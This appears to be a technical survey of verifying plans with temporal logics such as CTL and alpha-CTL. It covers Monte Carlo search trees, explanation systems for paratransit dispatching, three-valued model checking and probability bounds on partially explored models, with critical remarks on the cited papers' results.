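A formula can be true of an execution even when the robot carrying out the plan can't tell. Bertoli and colleagues' 2002 paper gives the example of a robot in a ring of rooms that all look alike. The robot doesn't know which room it starts in, and it must use a sensing action to learn whether the light in its current room is on. Lights in the other rooms can come on by themselves but never go off by themselves.

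In one plan, the robot goes round the ring forever, turning off every light it finds on. This satisfies AF(light 3 off), because the robot must eventually enter room 3. But the robot can't tell which room is room 3, and the light there may come on again after the robot leaves, so this plan wouldn't enable it to report that light 3 was off.

The paper therefore adds an operator K to CTL and calls the result K-CTL. K p means that p is true in every domain state compatible with the plan's actions and observations so far. No plan can satisfy AF K(light 3 off), but a plan can satisfy AF K(light 3 on) by having the robot turn on every light and count the rooms. After a full circuit, the robot can conclude that all the lights are on.

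To evaluate K exactly, the model must track the belief state, which is the set of domain states the robot could be in. With five rooms, there are 5 positions, 2⁵ light settings and a bit recording whether the last action was sensing, so there are 320 domain states and 2³²⁰ sets of them. A plan may reach only a small fraction of these sets, but tracking belief states exactly is still impractical for larger domains.

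The researchers replace the belief state with a monitor, a smaller machine that runs alongside the plan and reports a set of states. This set must include the true state but may be larger than necessary. A monitor with two states is enough for the plan that turns the lights on. It reports that any state is possible until the circuit is complete, and then that all the lights are on. A model checker can test the monitor with an AG formula, which requires the true state to be in the reported set at every step.

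A vague monitor can cause the checker to reject a good plan but not to accept a bad one, because K-CTL doesn't allow "not" in front of K. The researchers left open how to find a suitable monitor. *Planning with Extended Goals and Partial Observability* (Bertoli and Pistore, 2003) later gave an algorithm for building plans in this setting.

### Which action caused a transition?

Pereira and de Barros object that CTL formulas don't specify which action caused a transition. The goal of reaching g while passing only through states where r holds is written A[r U g] in CTL. In their example domain, one action in the start state may lead to a state where r fails, so the formula is false on the whole domain. But one policy avoids that action and always reaches g through states where r holds. A planner that relied on the CTL result would report that no solution exists.

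They concede that CTL can still check a policy that already exists. A[r U g] is true on the policy's execution structure, as it should be. Their stronger example is a robot that must reach a goal while always being able to get to a charging station within two steps, whether or not it visits one. Deleting the actions that the policy doesn't use also deletes the detours to the stations, so the formula fails. If those actions are left in, the formula again covers routes that the robot won't take.

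If only some outcome needs to lead to a station, ordinary CTL can still handle this in two passes. The first pass checks "station ∨ EX station ∨ EX EX station" on the whole domain and labels the states where it holds as "station near". The second pass restricts the model to the policy and checks A[station near U goal]. If the detour has to succeed whatever the outcomes of its actions, the first pass needs an operator that separates the choice of an action from its outcomes.

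Pereira and de Barros define such an operator in a logic they call α-CTL. Their ∀⊙φ holds in a state if *some* action there has only outcomes that satisfy φ. For two-van state d, with φ standing for "dropped off and time ≤ 30", the operators compare as follows:

| Formula at d | Meaning | Both vans available | Only the near van available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX φ | every outcome of every action is on time | false | false |
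| EX φ | some outcome of some action is on time | true | true |
| ∀⊙φ | some action has only on-time outcomes | true | false |

Only ∀⊙φ is true exactly when the dispatcher can guarantee an on-time arrival. The other α-CTL operators repeat this step in fixed-point computations like those for CTL. If the program also records which action made each state qualify, it produces a policy, so one computation tests whether the goal is achievable and builds a plan for it.

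dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues (2025), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL*, built a planner called PACTL-XR on this logic. Its goals have two parts, a condition to reach and a condition to preserve on the way. For a strong policy, the planner works backwards from the goal and adds a state-action pair only if all the outcomes are already in its set. For a strong cyclic policy it alternates between two phases. The first collects pairs with at least one outcome that leads towards the goal, and the second removes those that could end in a dead end, meaning a state from which the goal is out of reach.

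A version of the planner that uses binary decision diagrams was compared with two other planners, PRP and PR2, on finding strong cyclic policies. For each task, a planner scored 1 if it solved the task within a second, less if it took longer and 0 if it failed. The table gives the total scores.

| Domain | PRP | PR2 | PACTL-XR, goal only | PACTL-XR, dead ends described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 10.51 | 15 | 13.58 | 14.57 |
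| Triangle Tire | 10 | 10 | 9.92 | 9.99 |
| Island | 16.69 | 30 | 27.46 | 28.97 |
| Travelling | 10 | 10 | 9.93 | 9.99 |

PR2 had the best or joint-best score in every domain. PACTL-XR beat PRP in two domains, including Island, where PRP solved only two thirds of the tasks. In the last column, PACTL-XR could skip the second phase because it could recognise dead ends from the condition it had to preserve. The other two planners can't accept such a condition, so the fair comparison is with the "goal only" column. On that evidence, α-CTL makes planning for richer goals practical, but it doesn't make ordinary planning faster than the best alternative.

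For many checks, a simpler solution is to store the last action in the state. Bertoli and colleagues do this in the light example, where one bit of the state records whether the robot has just used its sensor. A rule about actions then becomes a rule about states. For example, "Never isolate a machine before approval" becomes AG(last = isolate → approved), provided that "approved" stays true once an operator gives approval.

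With this change, a checker can also judge the vans separately on the whole domain. At d, AX(last = far → time ≤ 30) is true and AX(last = near → time ≤ 30) is false. Plain CTL can even express ∀⊙φ for the two vans:

(EX(last = near) ∧ AX(last = near → φ)) ∨ (EX(last = far) ∧ AX(last = far → φ))

The EX parts ensure that the action is available. The formula covers one decision, so the user has to nest copies of it to cover several. α-CTL's "until" has no limit on the number of decisions, so nested copies can't replace it. The model also grows, because each state needs a separate copy for every action that can lead to it. With 1,000 states and 20 actions, there could be up to 20,000 copies, plus the initial state.

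## How are CTL formulas checked on a Monte Carlo search tree?

The models in the previous section came from a complete description of the domain. A paratransit service is too large to describe completely, because the next request could come from almost any address at any minute. Monte Carlo tree search samples possible futures and stores part of each one in a tree. An and colleagues treat that tree as a Kripke structure and check CTL formulas on it.

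### How the search grows its tree

Each node of the tree stands for a state and each edge for an action. The root is the current state. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, divide each iteration of the search into four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the algorithm moves down the stored tree, choosing one action at each node, until it reaches a state that the tree doesn't contain yet.
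2. Expansion: it adds that state to the tree as a new node.
3. Simulation: from the new node it plays on to the end with quickly chosen actions, often random ones, and records the total reward.
4. Backpropagation: it updates the visit counts and average rewards on the path back to the root.

During selection, the algorithm has to divide its effort between actions that have done well and actions it has hardly tried. Most implementations use a rule known as UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). It tries every action once and from then on picks the action a with the largest value of

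Q(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result so far of action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a in s. The constant C sets the weight of exploration. If results lie between 0 and 1, √2 is the usual first value to test for C.

Suppose the search has visited the root of the two-van problem 100 times. It tried the near van 90 times, with an average result of 0.8, and the far van 10 times, with an average of 0.6. The formula gives 1.12 for the near van and 1.56 for the far van, so the search tries the far van next despite its lower average. With 50 tries each and the same averages, the values would be 1.23 and 1.03, and the search would try the near van next.

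The search can stop at any moment and return the root action with the best average score. The tree is lopsided, with long branches under the actions that scored well and short ones elsewhere. It also leaves out most of what happened in the simulations, since each iteration usually stores only one new node. If a passenger is late in a part of a simulation that comes after the last stored node, the delay lowers an average but isn't recorded as a node, so a checker that reads nodes will miss it.

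### The paratransit planner

An and colleagues took their data and much of their model from *An Online Approach to Solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem* (Wilbur, Kadir and colleagues, 2022). The data are 25,843 trip requests that the transit authority in Chattanooga, Tennessee, received in the first half of 2021. Each new request starts a new search.

To simulate future demand, Wilbur and colleagues first draw the number of requests in a day from a normal distribution fitted to past data. They then draw that many trips from the historical record, giving more weight to trips that recur, since some passengers make the same journey every week. One such list may be unrepresentative, so the planner draws many lists, grows a separate tree for each, and averages every action's score over the trees. The future requests are fixed within each tree, so the branches come from the planner's choices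 and chance appears only in the differences between trees.

The original planner could also swap passengers between vehicles, so an average state had about 10²² possible actions. An and colleagues reduce this to one action per vehicle by leaving out swaps and always inserting the new pick-up and drop-off where they add the least travel time to the vehicle's existing route.

Every action has to respect two hard constraints. A vehicle may not carry more passengers than it has seats, and no passenger may spend longer on board than a fixed maximum. Beyond that, the planner maximises a reward:

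R = γ₁ · (N_t + N_d) / (requests assigned) + γ₂ · Σ (requested − actual pick-up time) + γ₃ · Σ (requested − actual drop-off time)

N_t is the number of passengers on board, N_d is the number already dropped off, and the γs are weights. If γ₃ is positive, dropping a passenger off 30 minutes early raises the reward by as much as dropping one off 30 minutes late lowers it. A passenger might object to waiting outside a closed clinic, so the dispatcher has reason to ask about early arrivals even though they raise the reward.

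### From a question to a formula

Dispatchers don't write CTL. They fill in the blanks of a prepared question, and the program turns the result into one or more formulas. For example, one template asks whether a given passenger will be picked up or dropped off early or late under the current assignment. Filling it in yields a tuple such as [passenger 1, drop off, late], which tells the program which state variables to compare. The main table in An and colleagues' paper lists four formulas:

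| Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|
| φ₁: AG(t_est ≤ t_p + t_a) | The estimated pick-up is no later than the requested time plus an allowance |
| φ₂: AG(v_o ≤ v_c) | The vehicle's occupancy never exceeds its capacity |
| φ₃: AG(t_est ≤ t_d + t_a) | The estimated drop-off is no later than the requested time plus an allowance |
| φ₄: AG(v_tt ≤ v_rt) | Total travel time stays within a reasonable limit |

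(Elsewhere they print the lateness formula with its inequality reversed, which changes what it means.)

A factual question, such as whether the pick-up will be on time, needs only φ₁. A contrastive question, which asks why the planner didn't choose some other vehicle, uses φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. The program first checks that vehicle's branch against the hard constraints, and checks punctuality only if they hold. If every check passes, the answer uses the planner's own scores instead. In one sample answer, the recommended vehicle scores 192 and the alternative 35. This comparison restates the planner's preference and doesn't use the formulas.

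A capacity check can also pass simply because the search tree leaves out the actions that would violate it. Wilbur and colleagues' planner discards infeasible actions before the search begins, so its trees cannot contain an overfull van, and a full vehicle may have no branch at all. An explainer built on such a planner would have to construct the rejected assignment and test it separately to show a dispatcher that vehicle 2 was full.

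A "what if" question uses all four formulas. It concerns an action that the search may have dropped after a few tries, so the explainer finds the node for that action and runs the search again from there. In the paper's example, this produces 74 new futures, and the passenger arrives about 33 minutes too early in 84% of them.

### What the checker does with the tree

The program loops over the nodes and evaluates the formula at each one. If the formula is false, the program flags the node and records details such as the delay in minutes. After the loop, it computes the share of violations, their average size and, for times, the earliest and latest values.

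The loop is enough because all four formulas are invariants, so the program can ignore the tree's edges. It needs no fixed-point iteration and doesn't use E or F. A database query could answer the same four questions. Even the version of CTL that An and colleagues define omits "until".

A dispatcher could ask questions that do need branching, such as whether it will still be possible, whatever happens next, to move this passenger to another van (AG EF). The only formula in the paper's appendix that isn't an invariant is AF(status = dropped off). Its value depends on the order of states along each branch and on what the checker assumes where a branch stops.

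The result also depends on the starting node. An and colleagues describe AG as covering all paths from the root, but the root's children include the vehicles that the planner rejected. To check only the recommended vehicle, the loop has to start at that vehicle's branch, just as the dispatcher in the two-van example had to delete the other van's transitions. Branches further down represent later assignments that the planner has only tried out. Some of these were probably poor choices that it would never make, but a delay caused by one of them still counts as a violation.

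### What the percentages measure

In the paper's running example, a passenger wants to arrive by 5:33 pm. According to the templated answer, the search simulated about 150 futures, and the suggested vehicle misses the requested time in about 10% of cases. The answer gives an average delay of 23 minutes, with a range of 19 to 27, and attributes the delay mainly to about four other stops on the way.

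The 23 minutes must be an average over only the late cases, since every delay in the range is at least 19 minutes. If the other 90% of cases count as zero delay, the average over all cases is 2.3 minutes. A dispatcher who reads that the "expected delay" is 23 minutes could reject a vehicle that is usually on time.

What the 10% refers to is less clear. The answer presents it as the percentage of times the vehicle is late, which suggests 15 of the 150 futures, but An and colleagues describe the calculation as covering all expanded nodes of the tree. The two can differ a lot. Take the near van's four states, n0 (assigned), n1 (on time), nj (in the jam) and n2 (late), as the nodes of a small tree:

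| What the program counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Nodes where "dropped off → time ≤ 30" is false | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Nodes where AG(dropped off → time ≤ 30) is false | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Probability of a late arrival | 10% |

The second row matches the earlier hand calculation, in which only n1 satisfied the formula. A program that evaluated the whole formula at each node would also count the late node's ancestors. An and colleagues record the delay at "that particular state", so they probably mean the first row. Neither count is a probability. A node the search reached 90 times counts as much as one it reached once, and the search deliberately visits promising branches more often.

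The template also presents the four stops as the main reason for the delay, but the program only gets the number of stops from the vehicle's route. To support that claim, it would have to remove stops and check whether the passenger then arrived on time.

### The user study

An and colleagues asked 82 people to rate the explanations. They recruited them through a mass email list and an institute's Slack channels, so most were not dispatchers: 73.1% knew little about paratransit, and 40.3% had never heard how Monte Carlo tree search works. (These percentages match 49 and 27 people out of 67, so some participants apparently skipped the background questions.)

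Each participant went through five scenarios, which An and colleagues call delayed arrivals, early arrivals, alternative plan violations, additional vehicles and prioritising distant vehicles. In each scenario, participants saw the planner's recommendation with three kinds of explanation: a map showing vehicles, passengers and any broken rules, much like an ordinary dispatching screen; a picture of the search tree with its states, actions and scores; and the new system's text. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood the explanation and that it was satisfying, seemed complete and helped them assess the planner's reliability.

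The text had the highest average on all four ratings in every scenario, and its lead was largest on reliability. Technical and non-technical participants both preferred it, but non-technical participants did so by a wider margin. Its lead also grew from the first scenario to the fifth. An and colleagues suggest that participants were learning to use the system, but the later scenarios also had more vehicles, so the effects of practice and difficulty are hard to separate.

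The study can't show that the logic was responsible. Participants could choose which questions to ask the text system, while the map and the tree were pictures. They may have preferred sentences to diagrams, or liked being able to ask questions. A comparison with text generated from the same tree without CTL would have isolated the logic's contribution. The formulas only scan for violations, so a few lines of ordinary code could have produced the same text.

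Participants also rated the three types of question. The paper's text ranks contrastive questions first for sufficient detail, but its table gives two different answers:

| Question type | All scenarios | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Plain average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4.33 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 4.07 | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.23 |
| Contrastive | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.40 | 4.54 | 4.14 | 4.35 | 4.37 |
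| What if | 4.35 | 4.29 | 4.15 | 3.95 | 4.11 | 4.39 | 4.18 |

Contrastive questions come last in the "all scenarios" column, although they lead in the first three scenarios and have the highest plain average across all five (calculated here from the table). Unequal numbers of ratings might explain the discrepancy, but only if roughly 60% of the "what if" ratings came from scenario 5. The differences in the overall column are at most 0.07, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.0, so they don't support a firm ranking. The text's other two rankings do match the overall column, where factual questions had the least irrelevant detail (2.40) and "what if" questions best conveyed the planner's accuracy (4.08).

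Survey participants reported that the text helped them assess reliability, but the survey did not test whether they judged plans more correctly, for example by counting how many bad recommendations they caught in a mixture of good and bad ones. People's impressions can be a poor guide to how well they catch errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They trusted and preferred explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but they caught more of its errors when the explanations showed similar meals.

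Understanding can be tested directly. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, showed 40 non-experts visualisations of path-planning algorithms at six levels of detail and tested their understanding. More detail generally made people more accurate and more confident. Some levels confused them, though, especially when an algorithm behaved unexpectedly, which is when a dispatcher is most likely to ask for an explanation.

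### Adding a language model

The prepared questions limited what a dispatcher could ask. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, let users type questions freely and use a language model to interpret them. The model first classifies each question as being about a particular decision or about how the system works in general. For general questions, the system retrieves relevant passages from a knowledge base of about 3,000 words.

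Each question about a decision falls into one of 26 types. Each type has its own prompt with worked examples, which a language model follows to write a logical statement. Ordinary code then computes the evidence from the search tree. Some evidence comes from a single node, some is an average over many nodes, and only comparisons between two branches use CTL model checking. A language model then writes the answer from the results.

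An and colleagues tested this with 620 questions, each repeated three times, and compared it with the same kinds of model working alone. FactCC is a classifier trained to detect whether a text is consistent with its source, and BERTScore measures how close a text's meaning is to that of a reference answer. The table gives the scores in per cent; "@1" and "@3" probably mean one attempt and the best of three.

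| System | FactCC @1 | BERTScore @1 | FactCC @3 | BERTScore @3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.77 | 6.15 | 34.62 | 12.31 |
| Llama with the framework | 67.88 | 86.54 | 83.27 | 97.50 |
| GPT-4o alone | 42.31 | 40.00 | 51.15 | 55.77 |
| GPT with the framework | 72.12 | 88.46 | 81.35 | 94.81 |

With the framework, Llama did about as well as GPT, so the evidence mattered more than the choice of model. But An and colleagues don't report whether the bare models received the search tree. If they didn't, they had no data for predicting how late a particular van would be, and the comparison shows the benefit of having the data rather than of using the logic. Even with the framework, more than a quarter of first attempts failed the FactCC test. A failure could mean a false statement in the answer or a mistake by the classifier.

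The follow-up system, LogiEx, appeared in 2026 at ICCPS, a conference on cyber-physical systems. It lets users specify conditions, such as a particular vehicle being unavailable, and starts a new search under them. In user studies, practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives. Its main reported improvements, up to 7.9 times on BERTScore and 1.6 times on FactCC, match ratios in the 2025 table (97.50 / 12.31 and 81.35 / 51.15), so they probably come from the same experiment and add no independent evidence.

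### Leaving out the logic

All these systems need someone to define question types, variables, formulas and scoring functions for each new application. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues argue in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) that this work is a serious obstacle, because even a small change to the planning problem can require an expert to redesign the mappings. Ayan Mukhopadhyay, a co-author of the paper, also worked on the two systems by An and colleagues.

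Their replacement gives the recorded tree to a language model, Llama 3.3, which identifies the state, action or path a question is about. A rule-based component with a person in the loop checks whether the tree contains enough evidence and requests more search if it doesn't. Llama 3.3 then writes an explanation from visit counts, average values and estimated risks.

They tested it on FrozenLake, a standard grid puzzle in which an agent crosses slippery ice and must avoid holes. The test set had 21 questions, each paired with a search tree:

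| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Question type | 18 of 21 |
| State the question concerns | 20 of 21 |
| Action the question concerns | 15 of 21 |
| Path the question concerns | 19 of 21 |
| Whether the tree has enough evidence | 21 of 21 |
| Answer passes every keyword check | 15 of 21 |

The perfect score belongs to the rule-based component, not the language model. The last row is a weak test, because it looks only for mentions of the chosen action, the action the user asked about and the risks. An answer can pass with the wrong numbers in it. (The counts for individual keyword checks also differ between the paper's text and its table.)

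The paper's sample answer, which explains why the agent went left, contradicts itself. It first gives the alternative, down, a risk rate of 34.1%, then a few lines later a rate of 78.4%. The rate for left is 58.4%, so down is much safer than left by the first figure and much more dangerous by the second. The answer concludes that left was preferable partly because of its "relatively lower risk", which is false if the first figure is right. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for being long and for leaving out one of the available actions, but they don't mention the contradiction.

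A template that reads a risk from one stored variable would print the same number both times. If the template's formula has a reversed inequality, every answer to that question will be wrong, and fluent wording will make the error harder to notice. But an engineer can find the mistake by reading the formula and fix it once. A language model can give a correct answer to one question and contradict it in the next, so testing a few answers gives less assurance about the rest. A newer model than Llama 3.3 would probably make fewer such errors, but rare errors are also harder for a dispatcher to catch.

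Some of the labour can be avoided without leaving the numbers to a language model. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) fills its templates with statistics that the search collects in any domain. The prototype runs in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, and needs no formulas for individual games. One statistic records the best and worst results still achievable from each node, so the prototype can report that a move leads to a proven win in two turns. The approach can't answer a question about lateness, which isn't a general search statistic. Kowalski and colleagues also find the templated text repetitive and too technical, and plan to have a language model rewrite it.

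Alternatively, a language model could write the answer, and a program could compare every number in it with the recorded tree. This check would have caught at least one of the two risk rates, and it requires no temporal logic. It wouldn't catch misread questions, such as the six for which Lu and colleagues' system picked out the wrong action. To let the dispatcher catch those, the system could show its interpretation of the question before answering.

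The sample screen in An and colleagues' survey offers seven questions. If a service asks the same seven about every request, writing and checking the formulas by hand takes modest effort and only has to be done once, and the result is more dependable than free generation. A language model is easier to justify when the questions vary or the planning problem keeps changing, provided that ordinary code still computes the figures.

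## What does a check of an incomplete search tree prove?

A search tree is a sample of the planning problem. If the simulator is accurate, every transition in the tree can happen, but many others that can happen are missing, especially far from the root and under actions that scored badly. A checker that treats the tree as a complete model counts everything missing from it as impossible.

Suppose the search has simulated the near van 20 times. Each simulation avoids the jam with probability 0.9, so the chance that no jam appeared in any of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If none did, the tree contains only the on-time arrival, so AG(dropped off → time ≤ 30) passes the check even though it is false.

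A false pass is more likely if the jam has its own state, nj, before the late arrival n2. Each simulation adds one new node, so the first one to hit the jam adds only nj, where the passenger is still aboard. The tree gains n2 only when a second simulation hits the jam. The formula therefore passes unless at least two of the 20 simulations hit the jam, which raises the chance of a false pass to 39%.

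The actions the search has tried least are the most likely to pass by mistake. After five simulations of the near van, there is a 59% chance that no jam has appeared. The search tries low-scoring actions least often, so a pass is least reliable when a dispatcher asks about a rejected van.

### What each verdict means

The table assumes that the simulator is accurate and that the checker treats the tree as the whole model.

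| Formula | If the checker returns "true" | If the checker returns "false" |
|---|---|---|
| AG p | No violation is stored, but there may be one outside the tree | p can fail under the choices in the tree |
| EF p | p is reachable under the choices in the tree | No p-state is stored, but there may be one outside the tree |
| AF p | Every stored branch reaches p, but a missing one may not | Conclusive only if a branch without p really ends or loops |
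| EG p | Conclusive only if a branch with p throughout really ends or loops | Every stored branch breaks p, but a missing one may not |

A bad node shows that some combination of actions and chance outcomes leads to a violation. This refutes AG for the whole set of choices in the tree, but the planner might never take those actions, so the recommended plan may still be safe.

For AF and EG, the result depends on how the checker treats leaves. Suppose a branch stops at nj because the search ran out of time. If the checker repeats the last state forever, the passenger never gets off and AF dropped off is false. If it ignores unfinished branches, the formula can be true. Neither result is justified, because the search hadn't reached the drop-off yet.

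### Why the share of violating nodes isn't a probability

An and colleagues report percentages of nodes, and the search adds more nodes to promising branches. If lateness lowers an action's score, the tree grows mainly where passengers are on time. The share of nodes with violations can then fall as the search continues, although the risk to the passenger hasn't changed.

The tree also includes later actions that the planner would not take. Suppose a second request arrives after the planner has assigned the first passenger to a van. Adding the second passenger to the same van makes the first one late, while using another van doesn't. The planner would use the other van, so the first passenger has no risk of being late. But the search tries both options, and half of the arrivals in its tree are late.

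Counting visits instead of nodes doesn't solve this. If the search tried the bad assignment in 10 of 100 visits, the result would be 10% when the true probability is zero. Visit counts do estimate probabilities once the actions are fixed and only chance remains, as long as the simulator draws outcomes with their true probabilities. (Independent simulations of a fixed policy meet both conditions.)

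### A third answer: unknown

In *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, Bruns and Godefroid (1999) let the checker return "unknown". They keep the explored part of the model and add one state, u, to represent everything else. All atomic propositions are unknown in u. Every explored state with an unexplored transition gets a transition to u, and u's only transition is to itself.

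The three values are ordered false < unknown < true. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. "Not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged. The quantifier A takes the lowest value over all paths, and E takes the highest. If the result is true or false, the formula has the same value in the full model.

For the near van, the results depend on what the search has stored:

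| Formula at n0 | Only the on-time arrival stored | Late arrival also stored, other outcomes possible | All outcomes stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG(dropped off → time ≤ 30) | unknown | false | false |
| EF(dropped off and time ≤ 30) | true | true | true |
| AF dropped off | unknown | unknown | true |

The false pass from the 20 lucky simulations has become "unknown". Further exploration can turn "unknown" into a definite verdict but cannot reverse a definite one.

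The program must identify where transitions are missing. If the model lists every outcome of an action, the program can find the missing ones by comparing the list with the tree. If the simulator only samples outcomes, every action that might involve chance needs a transition to u, however often the search has tried it.

The cost grows in the same way as for ordinary CTL checking. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Generalized Model Checking*, later showed that an existing checker can do the job in at most two runs:

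1. The pessimistic run replaces "unknown" with "false". If the formula still holds, the answer is "true".
2. The optimistic run replaces "unknown" with "true". If the formula still fails, the answer is "false".
3. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

Negation can make the pessimistic run pass a formula that should fail. If the run makes both "dropped off" and "time ≤ 30" false in u, the implication "dropped off → time ≤ 30" is true there, and the near van passes again. Bruns and Godefroid avoid this by giving each negated proposition its own label. The rule becomes AG(not dropped off ∨ time ≤ 30), and the pessimistic run sets the label "not dropped off" to false as well, so the formula fails in u.

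The method sometimes returns "unknown" when the answer is certain. "Either the rule always holds or it can be broken" is true of every model, but the method returns "unknown" for the whole statement if both halves are unknown. Bruns and Godefroid also define a stricter version that returns "unknown" only if some ways of completing the model satisfy the formula and others violate it. This version takes more computation, and when nothing has been explored, it amounts to checking whether any model could satisfy the formula.

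On a paratransit tree, three-valued checking would rarely return "true" for An and colleagues' AG formulas, because the tree omits most of the possible next requests at nearly every node. This result is accurate but doesn't help a dispatcher much.

Labelling unexplored states with whatever is certain about them can give more definite answers. For example, once a passenger has got off on time, no later request can make that drop-off late, so all futures from that point can be labelled "dropped off" and "time ≤ 30". Futures that branch off before the drop-off would still be unknown.

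### Bounds on what the search has missed

An unexplored outcome matters less if it is unlikely. When the model includes transition probabilities, a program can calculate how much the unexplored part could change the result. For each state, the program keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the probability of reaching a target, such as a violation. An unexplored state starts with L = 0 and U = 1.

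If the search has explored only the near van's on-time arrival, the probability of a late arrival is at least 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0 and at most 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The program can therefore guarantee that the risk is no more than 10%, even though no simulation has reached the jam. After the search explores the jam, both bounds equal 0.1.

In a state with several actions, the usual calculation takes the action with the highest value:

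U(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · U(s′)

L(s) follows the same equation. If the target is a violation, the maximum corresponds to the most harmful later choices. To judge a particular policy, the user first has to remove the actions that policy doesn't choose, as in a CTL check.

Bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP) uses these bounds to decide where to search. At each state in a run, the program picks the action with the highest upper bound, then draws an outcome with weight P · (U − L). Outcomes whose upper and lower bounds are equal have weight zero, so the search skips them. The program updates the bounds backwards along the run and stops when the gap between the start state's bounds is small enough.

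Loops can prevent the upper bound from falling. If two states lead to each other, each can keep a bound of 1 because the other has a bound of 1. (The van that never drops off its passenger satisfied the equation for AF in the same circular way.) Verification versions of BRTDP solve this by merging groups of states that a run could stay within forever.

Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues (2018), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, combined BRTDP with tree search. Plain Monte Carlo tree search gives only an estimate, with no bound on its current error. BRTDP avoids this problem but can be slow to reach unlikely states. In their example, a protocol breaks down after three failed messages in a row. Each failure is very unlikely and a success resets the count, so a BRTDP run can go back to the start an enormous number of times before it reaches the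 breakdown. A search tree soon includes the states after one and two failures, and new simulations can begin there.

They tested several combinations on 12 models, with a ten-minute limit. The table shows the one that performed most consistently, which uses BRTDP for the simulations below the tree. Value iteration is the standard method that updates every state. Times are medians in seconds, and a dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

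| Model | Total states | States the hybrid explored | Hybrid | BRTDP | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leader | 237,656 | 137,663 | 15.79 | 15.06 | 8.94 |
| mer | 17,722,564 | 4,710 | 4.79 | 3.63 | – |
| wlan | 5,007,548 | 530 | 0.07 | 0.08 | – |
| comp-firewire | 849,072 | 1,658 | 9.55 | – | 20.77 |
| comp-wlan | 23,832,932 | 1,794 | 2.25 | – | – |
| comp-zeroconf | 12,007,644 | 3,282 | 29.55 | – | – |

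The hybrid solved all 12 models, BRTDP nine and value iteration five. However, Ashok and colleagues had built six of the models around the case that is hard for BRTDP, and BRTDP solved the other six in about the same time as the hybrid. The number of states explored is better evidence for partial exploration, since fewer than 0.03% of the mer model's states were enough to determine the probability to within 10⁻⁶.

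The savings depend on the model. On the leader model, the hybrid explored 58% of the states and was slower than value iteration. *Of Cores* (2019), which develops a general framework for partial exploration, also concludes that the benefit depends on the model's structure. Ashok and colleagues set the exploration constant C to 25, far above the √2 that planners normally use, and lower values made their search slower. A tree built to find a good action quickly may therefore be poorly suited to proving bounds.

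In *Playing Games with your PET*, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2024) extended partial exploration to games in which an opponent makes some of the choices. Their example is a device choosing an address in a nearly empty network. Ten collisions in a row are so unlikely that their tool can leave the consequences unexplored and assume the worst outcome, with almost no effect on the result.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

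All these bounds can be wrong if the transition probabilities are. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) studies an agent that learns the model from experience and calculates bounds on the part it has discovered. The guarantee requires that part to have the right states and transitions, which is true only with high confidence. If the agent had never seen a jam and treated the near van's trip as certain, its upper bound on lateness would be 0.

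*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) allows the probabilities to vary within a stated range and calculates bounds for the worst case. Its planner, CAR-MCTS, tracks the probability of outcomes missing from the tree and assumes that each could earn anything between the lowest and highest possible reward at every remaining step.

With a reward of 1 for an on-time arrival and 0 for a late one, the near van's value lies between 0.9 and 1 before the search samples the jam. If the probability of a jam could be as high as 0.15, the lower bound drops to 0.85. The far van, whose outcome is certain, has a value of exactly 1. Sampling the jam lowers the near van's upper bound to at most 0.9, so CAR-MCTS can prune the near van and certify the far van as the best choice. If it runs out of time before it can certify an action, it returns its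 best candidate, marked as uncertified, along with the bounds.

In tests on grids of slippery ice, the method took 5–6 milliseconds per decision as the grid grew from 100 states to more than a million, while a competing robust planner's time rose from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds. The tests didn't measure how narrow the bounds were. Missing outcomes count at every remaining step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a missing probability of 0.1 with ten steps to go leaves a gap of up to 1 between the bounds. In paratransit, where a few samples cover little of the possible demand, the bounds could be too wide to be useful.

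The approach grew out of Barenboim and Indelman's *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2023), which bounds the best achievable value from a partial tree when the agent can't observe the whole state. That version assumes the probabilities are known.

### Pruning the tree with a formula

A planner can also use the formula during the search. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) calls a formula used this way symbolic advice. The advice describes acceptable finite runs, such as those in which no passenger arrives late.

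Selection advice removes actions from the tree. An action a₀ stays only if the agent can guarantee an acceptable run after taking it, whatever chance does:

∀s₁ ∃a₁ ∀s₂ ∃a₂ … : the run satisfies the formula

In words, there must be a suitable action in every state that may follow a₀, then another in every state that may follow that action, and so on. α-CTL separates choices from outcomes in the same way. The far van passes this test, but the near van fails because no later action can undo the jam.

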